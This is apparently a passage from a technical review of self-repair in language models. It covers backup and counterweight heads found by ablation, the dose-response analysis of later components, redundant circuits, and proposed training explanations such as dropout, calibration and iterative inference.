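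The researcher also has to know the primary set in advance. The set need not be complete, since supplying one name mover instead of three still gave a score of 0.94. Adding four wrong heads to the three name movers did more harm, lowering the score to 0.74. For a behaviour that nobody has studied, finding a good primary set may take most of the effort.

The labels from GPT-2 small have two problems. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their effects after deleting the name movers, so a method can score well partly by repeating that procedure. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five heads without deleting anything, and their ranking scored 0.983 on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results also suggest that three of the eight labelled backups barely respond to the loss of the name movers. If so, a method that looks for growth shouldn't be expected to rank those three highly,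 and a perfect score would not be the right target.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without backups, a researcher may find several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each subset of its neurons and connections as a separate network and found 85 that always gave the right answer. When they described the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, an average of 535.8 descriptions fitted each circuit's activations.

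Increasing the network from two to five neurons per hidden layer raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the median, at least up to four gates, which suggests that much of the ambiguity comes from unused capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. These are toy networks, so the counts are weak evidence of how many circuits a language model would have.

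These counts also do not measure redundancy. The 535.8 descriptions of a circuit all refer to the same neurons, so they are not evidence of spare parts. Even different circuits may share the part that produces the behaviour. If a network has one essential path and three neurons that do nothing, a researcher can include or leave out each idle neuron and get eight working circuits, all of which would fail if the path were deleted. Physical redundancy requires another part of the network that can produce the behaviour without that path, and only a deletion can test for it.

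In language models the two can be connected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of tokens by copying from its earlier occurrence. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and ran a greedy search three times for each model in each condition.

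The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but this does not necessarily mean that the models process those tokens differently. Connections found for one frequency band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran their tests on small transformers trained to use two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests detected the difference.

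The usual way of evaluating circuits had hidden much of this. When researchers test a circuit that includes one connection from a head, they often leave all of that head's outgoing connections in place. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search had selected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to redundant pathways. If several connections can each be removed without harm, small differences in the input decide which one a greedy search keeps, as with A and B in the OR gate. That is plausible, but one would also expect the shared core's 99 per cent if many of the varying connections contribute very little. To show that these connections are backups, someone would have to delete the core and measure whether they then contribute more.

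## Whether backups switch on or always push back, 2026

If deleting a head makes a later component contribute more to the right answer, the deletion may have recruited a component that had been idle. Or it may have released one that had been contributing less in response to the head's signal. Gong and colleagues favour recruitment and describe backup heads as dormant until the primary heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, argues for release, claiming that later components oppose the signal all the time and that researchers notice this only when they remove the signal.

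A single deletion cannot show whether a backup switches on or always pushes back, because it measures the backup's effect only before and after. Suppose a component lowers the right answer's score by 0.3 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 after the deletion. Its effect may change steadily as the signal weakens, or it may stay at −0.3 until most of the signal is gone and then jump. Telling these apart requires measurements at intermediate signal strengths and a way to quantify those strengths.

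### A scale for the strength of a signal

The researchers built such a scale for a task in which a model judges statements true or false, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They paired each of 1,208 known facts, such as "The Colosseum is in Rome", with a false statement that gave a different answer of the same type, such as "The Colosseum is in Paris". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598. They then measured the margin, which is the average score for "true" in its various spellings minus the average for "false". They reversed the sign for false statements so that a positive margin always means a correct verdict.

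In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing their values with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53 to 57 per cent. This swap reverses the core's signal, so removing the signal would presumably cut the margin by about half as much.

Write *a* for a core neuron's activation on a statement, *a*′ for its activation on the partner, and *m* for the midpoint between them. If an experimenter sets the neuron to any value *v*, the dose is

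$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the model intact, and a dose of −1 is the full swap. At 0, the neuron's value is midway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. On the true statement, the dose is 2 × (3 − 0)/(1 − 5) = −1.5, which reverses the neuron's signal and goes past a full swap. On the false statement, the dose is +1.5, which makes the signal stronger than normal.

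Mean ablation can produce equally extreme doses when a neuron's two activations are close together, because the formula divides by the difference between them. The largest dose from mean ablation in the study was 5.1. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation put name mover 9.6 outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of sentence pairs, but put 9.9 outside it on only 8 per cent. With resample ablation, replacing a true statement's activation with one from another true statement keeps the dose near 1, while using one from a false statement brings it close to −1.

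Some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda saw could come from unmeasured differences in dose. This is untested, since the study did not repeat their experiment on ordinary text.

For any fixed replacement value, the doses on the two statements in a pair cancel, as −1.5 and +1.5 do here, so a deletion averaged over both statements acts like dose 0. A deletion can remove the core's signal, but only a swap can reverse it.

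### Measuring a later part at each dose

To find out what a later part does at a given dose, the researchers used one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to the chosen dose on a statement and record the margin.
2. Set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record the later part's activation there.
3. Return to the original statement with the core still at that dose, give the later part the activation recorded in step 2, and record the margin again.

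The part's contribution, *E*, is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. It is positive if the part was supporting the correct verdict and negative if the part was working against it. The core has the same dose in both runs, so the damage from disturbing it cancels in the subtraction. *E* is a total effect, so it includes what the part does through other components, which studies of direct effects can miss.

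The law proposed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The first term, own, is the part's contribution at dose 0, when the core is the same on both statements. Any difference between the statements that still affects the part must have reached it by another route. The slope γ measures how strongly the core's signal affects the part's contribution, and in which direction.

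The table compares an invented part (own = 0.5, γ = −0.8) with a switch that behaves the same at doses 1 and 0 but jumps at a dose of 0.25.

| Dose on the core | Part that follows the law | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The part that follows the law goes from opposing the answer to supporting it as the dose falls below 0.625, where 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0. Its rule stays the same throughout. Deletion acts like dose 0, so it would raise both parts from −0.3 to 0.5, but at half strength they differ by 0.4.

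The paper calls any part with a negative slope a counterweight and any with a positive slope a relay. "Counterweight" therefore covers much more than the parts that oppose the answer in the intact model. For example, a backup head whose contribution rises from 0.1 to 1.5 after a deletion has own = 1.5 and γ = −1.4 if its contribution follows a line, so it counts as a counterweight even though it never opposes the right answer.

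### Results in four models

The researchers used the weights alone to choose which later parts to test. They selected parts whose output raises or lowers the scores of words about truth and falsity, such as "wrong", "fake" or "genuine". Most were single MLP neurons, and the rest were single channels or fixed combinations of channels in attention heads and MLPs. The paper calls all of them directions because each writes a fixed vector in varying amounts. Of the 97 directions selected, 81 came after the core and could respond to it.

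The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, and was negative for 52 and positive for 16. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes near zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The ratio of 52 to 16 describes this selection and need not hold for the models as a whole. In Qwen alone, the study tested only 22 of the 6,310 candidates found by searching the weights.

One neuron from each model shows the pattern. The figures are averages over true and false statements, and the dose 0 figures come from the fitted lines.

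| Model | What the neuron does to the scores | Intact | Dose 0 | Dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Lowers "lie" | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gemma | Raises "wrong" | −1.07 | −0.22 | 0.54 |
| Qwen | Lowers "false" | −2.87 | −1.79 | −0.51 |
| Mistral | Raises "false" | −0.76 | −0.39 | 0.04 |

All four oppose the correct verdict in the intact model and still oppose it, though less, at dose 0. Deletion would therefore weaken their opposition without turning them into supporters. The paper's larger reversals, such as the Qwen neuron becoming a strong supporter, appear only at doses from −3 to −7, which no natural input produces. The study found 53 directions that switched between opposition and support, 32 of them only beyond a full swap.

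The amount of compensation also differs greatly between models. After a full swap in Gemma, the single neuron in the table offset 17 per cent of the margin lost on true statements and 25 per cent on false ones. The Llama neuron had the steepest slope of any tested in that model, but its contribution changed by only 0.07, compared with an average margin of about 3.9 in the intact model. The study does not estimate how much of each model's total self-repair comes from the 68 directions.

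Some parts with negative slopes support the correct verdict. Two directions in Mistral each add about 0.2 to it in the intact model, and slightly more as the core weakens. They are weak evidence for permanent opposition, because the core's signal reduces their support.

### How straight the lines are

The 68 directions qualified on slope alone, so the count could include curved responses with a clear upward or downward trend. To test straightness separately, the researchers fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1, and then measured all 81 directions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 per cent of the variance in the new measurements in Mistral, 80 per cent in Gemma, 90 per cent in Qwen and 91 per cent in Llama. The typical error was about 9 per cent of a direction's full range.

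These results depended on using separate values of "own" for true and false statements. With a single value for both, the Mistral lines predicted worse than each direction's average.

The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. By the study's error measure, a curve with a squared term fitted about six times better than the line, and joining the neighbouring measurements fitted about four times better. The paper acknowledges that the test does not favour a line over other smooth shapes. It also reports that adding the squared term changed the slopes by only 0.6 to 2.5 per cent, but this change is a poor measure of how curved the responses are, because even a large squared term hardly affects the slope when doses are spaced evenly on either side of zero.

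Even so, the test is evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these directions. A part that jumped between two doses would usually have produced a value far from the midpoint of its neighbours. The evidence supports the law only between −1 and 1, because most responses level off beyond a full swap. Ten of the 68 directions stayed linear past that point.

The slopes are also partly predictable from the weights. The researchers compared the vector the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream. Closer matches tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. But the match does not predict the slope's sign, so it cannot identify a counterweight. The match also correlates about as strongly with how much a direction contributes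 in the intact model as it does with the slope.

A non-zero slope does not prove that the part itself responded, either, because *E* also depends on what later components do with the part's output, and the core can change that. For example, one Qwen neuron is in the same layer as a core neuron, so the core cannot affect it. Its activation did not change during the swap, but its measured contribution changed by 0.21. The paper leaves open how much of the effect in other directions comes from such changes in later components.

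### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

The researchers then studied the heads for which Wang and colleagues coined the term "backup". They paired sentences that differed only in which of two names was the right answer, and used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. This left ten heads in layers 10 and 11 to test, with 300 sentence pairs at each dose.

| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
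| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Not on Wang and colleagues' list | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No, flat |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No, flat |

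The seven heads that follow the law all have negative slopes, and the paper takes this to show that the reported backups are counterweights. Only four of the seven are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups. Of the other three, head 11.6 is also labeled a backup by the paper. Head 10.0 is a name mover and raises the score of the right name in the intact model. Head 10.7, whose slope is seven times the next largest, had already been explained by copy suppression.

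The response of 11.10 seems to be curved because this head reacts to the name movers largely through 10.7, which was itself changing. When the researchers added 10.7 to the core, so that they controlled it too, the variance in 11.10 explained by a straight line rose from 41 to 97 per cent, and the line's slope nearly quadrupled. None of the other heads changed much. McDougall and colleagues had already described how 11.10 depends on 10.7.

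Heads 10.1 and 10.6 did not measurably respond to the swap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found no response in 10.1 to the loss of the name movers. The result for 10.6 is harder to explain, because Gong and colleagues use that head as their example of a dormant backup, and its direct contribution tripled when they deleted the name movers.

The count of seven depends on how the test is run. In the GPT-2 results, each head's replacement activation apparently came from the intact model, whereas in the factual experiments it came from a model with the core at the same dose. When the researchers used the second method on GPT-2, all ten heads passed, but the lines predicted new doses less accurately. Leaving out the measurements on the intact model caused two of the ten to fail and one head in layer 8 to pass, even though the swap cannot affect layer 8. The classification of the weaker heads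 is therefore uncertain, though the large slope of 10.7 is secure.

### Opposition between neighbouring layers

If later parts of a model always push back, the effect should be visible in an undamaged model. The partial reversal between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues reported in September 2026 is evidence of this for whole layers. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2 in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs. Layers further apart wrote in unrelated or similar directions. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and came mostly from the MLPs. The outputs of different attention layers tended to point in similar directions.

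A value of −0.2 is substantial for vectors with thousands of dimensions. For two independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, even −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from the expected value of zero. Against a stricter baseline, with vectors drawn from the two layers' actual outputs, a typical case was about three standard deviations from the mean.

Patrawala and colleagues also multiplied one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2 before the next layer read it, and measured the cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs. The similarity fell almost linearly as the factor rose. The next layer opposed the earlier layer's output more than usual when that output was doubled, and there was no sudden switch between doubling and complete removal.

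Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer would respond to a small change in each direction of its input, then looked at the 50 directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output. The next layer almost completely cancelled one group of these directions and strengthened the other by about half. This result is the basis for their untested idea that layers reject unsuitable outputs from the layer before.

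Untrained models do not show this opposition. It develops during pretraining and does not depend on later instruction tuning. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training, began to appear in the middle layers by 21 per cent, after about half a trillion tokens, and then strengthened and spread. It developed the same way in two OLMo 2 models.

These findings make permanent opposition more plausible in general, but they do not explain the specific parts in dispute. GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern between neighbouring layers, and the best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. In the four larger models, some of the neurons that opposed the verdict were in the layer right after a core neuron, but those with the steepest slopes were further away, so opposition evidently also acts over distances longer than one layer. Llama's core neuron is in layer 18, and the neuron with the steepest slope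 is in layer 23. In Mistral, the core is in layers 19 and 20, and the neuron with the steepest slope is in layer 31.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The measurements in Gong and colleagues contradict the idea of an abrupt switch almost as clearly as those in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. When they weakened the name movers in four equal steps, they also measured how much the logit difference fell if they then deleted a known backup. The average loss rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. If *s* is the remaining strength of the name movers, from 1 in the intact model down to 0, these figures fit

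$$\text{loss from deleting a backup} \approx 0.104 - 0.057\,s$$

This is also a straight line with a negative slope. But the loss is positive even in the intact model, so on average the backups were already helping, rather than inactive or pushing against the right answer. The same is true of the group as a whole. Deleting all eight known backups caused a loss of 0.30 in the intact model and 1.02 after the name movers were removed.

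A completely dormant backup can also follow the dose law. In the small example that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the backup contributes 1 − *q*, where *q* is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them. If *q* can take values in between, this is a line with own = 1 and γ = −1. In the intact model, the two terms cancel, so the backup contributes nothing. A negative slope is therefore not enough to distinguish a backup from a part that pushes back. The distinction also depends on what the part contributes in the intact model, which varies from head to head.

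Head 10.7 and the neurons in the table are better described as permanently opposing the correct answer, since they work against it in the intact model and do so less as the signal weakens. Most of the backup heads are better described as held back by the name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that backups attend less to "Mary" when the name movers copy her name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this connection is always present and needs no detector of damage. But it only reduces a backup's support for the right answer and doesn't make the backup oppose it.

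The most important remaining difference may be what each experiment removed. A swap changes which name the name movers favour. At dose 0, their output is the average of what they write for "Mary" and what they write for "John", so anything common to the two stays at full strength. Deletion by zero ablation removes the common part as well. A head that responded to a general sign that some name had been copied would behave the same throughout the swap but react strongly to the deletion.

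That could explain head 10.6's behaviour. The choice of name movers cannot explain it, because the third one, 10.0, is in the same layer as 10.6 and does not affect it, so both experiments changed the same two relevant heads, 9.6 and 9.9. McDougall and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since most backups responded mainly to something in the name movers' output other than the part that directly favours "Mary". Nobody has shown that this unidentified signal is the same for every name. The experiments also used different measures. The tripling was in 10.6's direct effect, while the flat line showed its total effect.

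The law also does not cover some possible backups. A part that comes on only when the core's signal is weak, whichever answer the signal favours, would contribute nothing at dose 1, something at dose 0 and nothing at −1. The best straight line through those points is flat, so the part would fail the test for a slope and not be counted. According to the paper's appendix, the results do not rule out parts that become active only under ablation.

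### Three figures for normalisation

The accounts also seem to disagree about how much repair comes from the final normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the share at 4.5 per cent at most, while Rushing and Nanda estimated about 30 per cent. The lower figure comes from an audit of one direction in each of three models, using 50 pairs per model. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it cannot turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one.

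The experiments also differed in their effect on the residual stream. Deletion usually shortens it, but a swap replaces the component's value with another, which can lengthen the stream at large doses. The paper states that its 4.5 per cent figure does not apply to deletions.

When Gong and colleagues deleted heads in GPT-2 small while holding the scaling factors at their normal values throughout the model, the known backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth (the increase in how much deleting them changed the output). Normalisation could account for the remaining fifth or so. Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent has a different denominator, because it is a share of the deleted head's direct effect, while growth is based on squared changes in the scores. All three figures could be correct, and normalisation is not the main cause of what the backup heads do according to any of them.

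### An experiment that could decide

No published experiment has tested both accounts in the same way. An experiment in GPT-2 small could do this by weakening name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in two ways on the same sentences. The first series would gradually shift their output from "Mary" to "John", as in the dose experiments. The second would gradually reduce their whole output to zero. In both, the experimenter would use many small steps, hold the normalisation fixed, and record each later head's output and total effect.

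Both series should also include steps above normal strength, which neither study tried on the name movers. If a head responds to the name movers all the time, strengthening their signal by a quarter should lower the head's contribution further. A backup that switches on only when they weaken contributes nothing at normal strength, so it should stay at zero. Its contribution would bend sharply at some point below normal strength, and the fine steps would locate that point.

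If head 10.6 stayed flat in the first series and rose in the second, the choice of signal would explain the disagreement over it, and the shape of the rise would show whether the head switches on. The dose experiments in the larger models used mostly MLP neurons, so running the same test on attention heads in Llama or Gemma would show whether backups there behave like those in GPT-2 small.

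## Why training might produce redundancy

McGrath and colleagues used the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's distinction between what a trait is for and how it develops to make sense of parts that help only after another part is deleted. They suggested that this compensation might have been useful during training even if it does nothing for the finished model.

### Dropout and natural dropout

Wang and colleagues proposed dropout as the explanation. Dropout is not necessary, since the DeepMind model compensated without it, but it could still have contributed in GPT-2 small. If it did, otherwise identical models should compensate more when trained with higher dropout rates. Equal compensation at every rate would be evidence against a contribution from dropout.

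*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly as a model was fine-tuned on the indirect object task, until an abrupt change. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit may have produced more backup heads. But it measures repair in logits, not as a share of the head's direct effect. If fine-tuning doubled the head's direct effect from 2 to 4 logits and later components compensated for 70 per cent of it throughout, repair would rise from 1.4 to 2.8 logits without any new backup heads.

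McGrath and colleagues conjectured a "natural dropout", in which training occasionally breaks components. If this happens, a network that could withstand the breaks would have an advantage. But the breaks would probably have to be frequent to favour backups, because gradient descent responds only to the loss at the current step. Ordinary dropout includes the damage in that loss, whereas a rare break affects the loss only in the steps that follow, and those steps might rebuild the broken component instead.

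If the conjecture is right, heads will sometimes lose their functions during training while the model's performance barely changes. Gentler training, in which fewer components break, should also produce less compensation. Finding strong compensation in a model before any of its components had broken would count against the conjecture.

### Calibration and other useful work

Compensation may instead be a by-product of something that helps the undamaged model. Repair by the final normalisation is one example. Compensation may also come from calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

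Training rewards extra confidence very little and penalises misplaced confidence heavily. When a model is choosing between two tokens and its preferred one is ahead by 5 logits, raising the lead to 6 reduces the loss by 0.004 if that token is right and increases it by 0.996 if it is wrong. The larger lead lowers the average loss only if the model is right more than 99.6 per cent of the time. A component that restrains such leads can therefore be useful in training, and it will restrain them less when an experimenter deletes the source of the confidence.

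To test part of the idea that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence, McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's output from GPT-2 small's final scores. Most heads made the predictions more concentrated and the model more overconfident. Head 10.7 did the opposite more strongly than any other head, and negative heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stood out for spreading the predictions. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be incidental, because a head that formed to suppress careless copying would have the same effect. They suggest examining checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the period when a negative head is forming. If the head helps most where the model was extremely confident in a wrong token, that would favour the calibration explanation. If it helps mainly with weak predictions, calibration is unlikely to be why it formed.

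Some neurons regulate confidence more directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes final-layer neurons that change the size of the residual stream, so the final normalisation rescales every score. The directions they write in have almost no direct effect on any particular token's score. On repeated text, induction heads lower the model's confidence through these neurons. Deleting the induction heads should therefore raise the remaining scores, though the paper presents this as a study of confidence, not self-repair.

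Calibration more easily explains why some heads counteract others than why some act as backups, but it might apply to backups too. Once one head has copied "Mary" at full strength, a second head that does the same adds confidence that rarely reduces the loss. Training would then push later heads to attend less to a name that earlier heads have copied, which is what McDougall and colleagues observed. Nobody has tested whether the pattern arose this way.

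The counterweights in larger models arise before instruction tuning. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found the same responses in the base versions of its four models, but does not explain why models have them.

### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda favour a broader explanation, iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the error in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. The idea goes back to the 2016 account of residual networks in which each block refines an estimate. Under this explanation of self-repair, an early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing, and several later heads can do it. The first head to read the signal copies the name and also writes a signal that the task is done, so the others contribute little. If an experimenter deletes that head, the original signal is still there and a later head responds to it.

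Rushing and Nanda looked for such a "done" signal by adding a head's output back into that head's own input. Some heads, such as head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, then contributed less to the right token, in proportion to the amount added. Others contributed more, and some contributed less on some tokens and more on others, so the signal is at most a feature of certain heads.

When GPT-2 small's backup heads were fed the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. This shows that the information that prompts copying is already present at that depth and that the backups can act on it. It is weaker evidence about a "done" signal, because the swap is equivalent to deleting every head and MLP in between, and any of those deletions might have caused the copying.

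Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the idea that successive layers refine a prediction. They informally observed that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to undergo repair. Some circuits need heads to act in a fixed order. For example, S-inhibition heads must act before the name movers they steer, and a later layer cannot easily take over such a middle step. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reported weak dependence between layers in the second half of a model, which also fits poorly with the idea because refinement requires each layer to respond to the current prediction.

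A sharper test of iterative inference would ablate a head on tokens where it supports the wrong answer. If later layers reduce error, they should not restore that head's contribution. If they restored wrong answers as readily as right ones, iterative inference would be a much less convincing explanation of repair.

### Interference between features

McGrath and colleagues also mention in passing that superposition might cause the hydra effect. In superposition, a model stores more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A component that reads one feature then also picks up some noise from others.

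They do not say how this would lead to compensation, but it could happen in at least two ways. Several heads might write spare copies of the same feature with independent errors, which partly cancel, so four such heads would have half the noise of one. Or later components might subtract the interference that an earlier one causes, and stop when the interference is gone. Either way, redundancy should shrink as a model gets more dimensions for the same number of features, and mostly disappear once every feature has a direction to itself. No published experiment has tested this prediction.

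Extra heads can add noise instead of reducing it. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a single attention layer simple enough to solve exactly, and finds that redundant heads add lasting variance to the output unless the attention normalisation suppresses them. The paper contrasts this with models of in-context regression, where redundant parts become harmless in the limit. The solvable model has no residual stream, so it is only weak evidence about transformers, but it gives a reason training might sometimes remove redundant heads.

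### Recovery from corrupted context

Models never lose heads in normal use, but they do receive damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained two small attention-only transformers only on correct number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, to predict how they continue. They then replaced some of the numbers, but never the last, and checked whether the model still continued the sequence correctly.

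They also disabled some or all of the eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model by making each disabled head spread its attention evenly over the preceding positions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over which layer was targeted.

| Numbers replaced by zero | All heads working | 4 heads disabled | 6 heads disabled | 8 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
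| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

No single layer's attention pattern can have been essential, because the average in the first row would have fallen to about 85 if disabling one layer had reduced accuracy to zero. But these results are total effects, so they do not show whether other layers compensated.

Garg and Beck tested where the recovery took place by restoring the activations of individual positions to their values from the uncorrupted run. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's score about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and near the output almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on question-answering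 tasks.

Training text contains misspellings and missing words, so a second route to the answer would often be useful. That redundancy could also support self-repair, because a later component may be missing the same signal whether someone has deleted an attention head or the text lacked the clue that the head detects. Garg and Beck do not make this argument, and they describe the two kinds of recovery as related but distinct.

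Their experiments give it limited support. The small models trained on clean inputs but with a dropout rate of 0.1, so they had still experienced internal damage during training. The sequences are also redundant, since a few intact neighbours are enough to work out the step. When the model answered correctly, its state at the final position stayed close to its state in the uncorrupted run in every layer, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but in failures the similarity fell to about 0.40. Much of the damage in the successful cases may never have reached that position, leaving little to repair.

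Fine-tuning could test whether tolerance of bad input and tolerance of deleted heads have a common source. The 10-layer model's accuracy originally fell to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the numbers were corrupted. After Garg and Beck fine-tuned it on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell that far only when 90 per cent were corrupted. Accuracy on clean sequences dropped only from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent. If the two kinds of tolerance do have a common source, later heads in the fine-tuned model should also compensate more for an ablation, but Garg and Beck did not measure this.

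### Several induction heads for one job

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, observed redundancy developing in a two-layer attention-only transformer trained without dropout. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images. The labels were random, so the model had to find the earlier copy of the repeated image and copy its label, which is what an induction head does.

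All eight heads in the second layer learned to do this to some degree, although one was nearly enough. The full model was 99.99 per cent accurate. Deleting the strongest head, head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and deleting any other head made almost no difference. With head 3 as the only one left in its layer, accuracy was still about 98 per cent. The heads are spare copies, but because they run in parallel in the last layer, none can respond to the loss of another.

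Singh and colleagues then retrained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer. Every version reached near-perfect accuracy, but later than the full model. The extra heads therefore helped the model learn faster, even though the finished model hardly needed them. Once the model was almost always right, the remaining loss was presumably too small to drive their removal.

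The heads also influenced one another's learning. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and became the strongest in the full model. Head 1 was among the slowest on its own but was the second to emerge in the full model, so having head 3 already in place may have made head 1's function easier to learn.

Training does not always turn spare capacity into redundancy. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained small transformers to sort numbers. In 20 one-layer models with two heads, either head was large enough to do the whole job, but deleting one made every model lose most of its accuracy because training had divided the work between them. Removable heads were more common in two-layer models with four or eight heads per layer.

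### Heads that take over from one another

Copies that form early in training do not necessarily keep their function. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four tasks, including indirect object identification, they searched at each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

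In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a head that continues series such as "Monday, Tuesday", but it lost this function towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable through such changes.

The method for solving the indirect object task also stayed the same. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step of the circuit. In models from 160 million parameters up, name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70 per cent of the last step at the checkpoints tested, and the earlier steps generally scored above 50 per cent. Circuits in larger models had more components, and their membership changed less often.

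Michel and colleagues found signs that training settles the relative importance of heads early. Tigges and colleagues point out that earlier studies of how components form covered at most about 50 million tokens, too few to show components exchanging roles later in training.

Natural dropout would lead us to expect these exchanges, and Pythia models have no ordinary dropout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have kept performance stable, but they did not test it. Their later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. Another head could have learned the role from scratch in that time, so stable performance does not show that a backup already existed. One test would be to delete head 4.6 just before it lost its role and see whether the heads that later replaced it respond immediately.

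Later studies give mixed evidence on how common such exchanges are. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) deleted heads at different checkpoints of Pythia-14M and measured how well the model distinguished the meanings of ambiguous words. Deleting head 3.1 did more harm early in training and deleting 3.2 did more harm later, while deleting both did harm more consistently throughout. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), by contrast, the weaker induction heads of a 14-million-parameter model kept their function throughout training, even when the researchers altered the training data to strengthen or weaken them.

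One kind of redundancy increases with training. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) trained GPT-2 from scratch and measured how well a linear formula could predict an attention layer's output from the vector already at that position. The score, where 1 is perfect prediction, rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. This measurement involves no deletion, so it doesn't show whether other parts of the model would compensate for a missing one. It does suggest that much of what attention supplies is increasingly available elsewhere, and a backup would need that information to restore a missing signal. The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found also grows during training, so spare information and active cancellation can develop together.

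### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these explanations can be true at once, because they account for different things. Faster learning explains spare copies, but not why a later head would respond to a deletion. Calibration explains counterweights. Iterative inference is the most direct explanation of backups, and it overlaps with calibration, since a layer that corrects the current prediction must sometimes lower a score that is too high. Dropout may add to any of these in the models that use it. Superposition and recovery from corrupted text remain possible, but neither has been tested directly.

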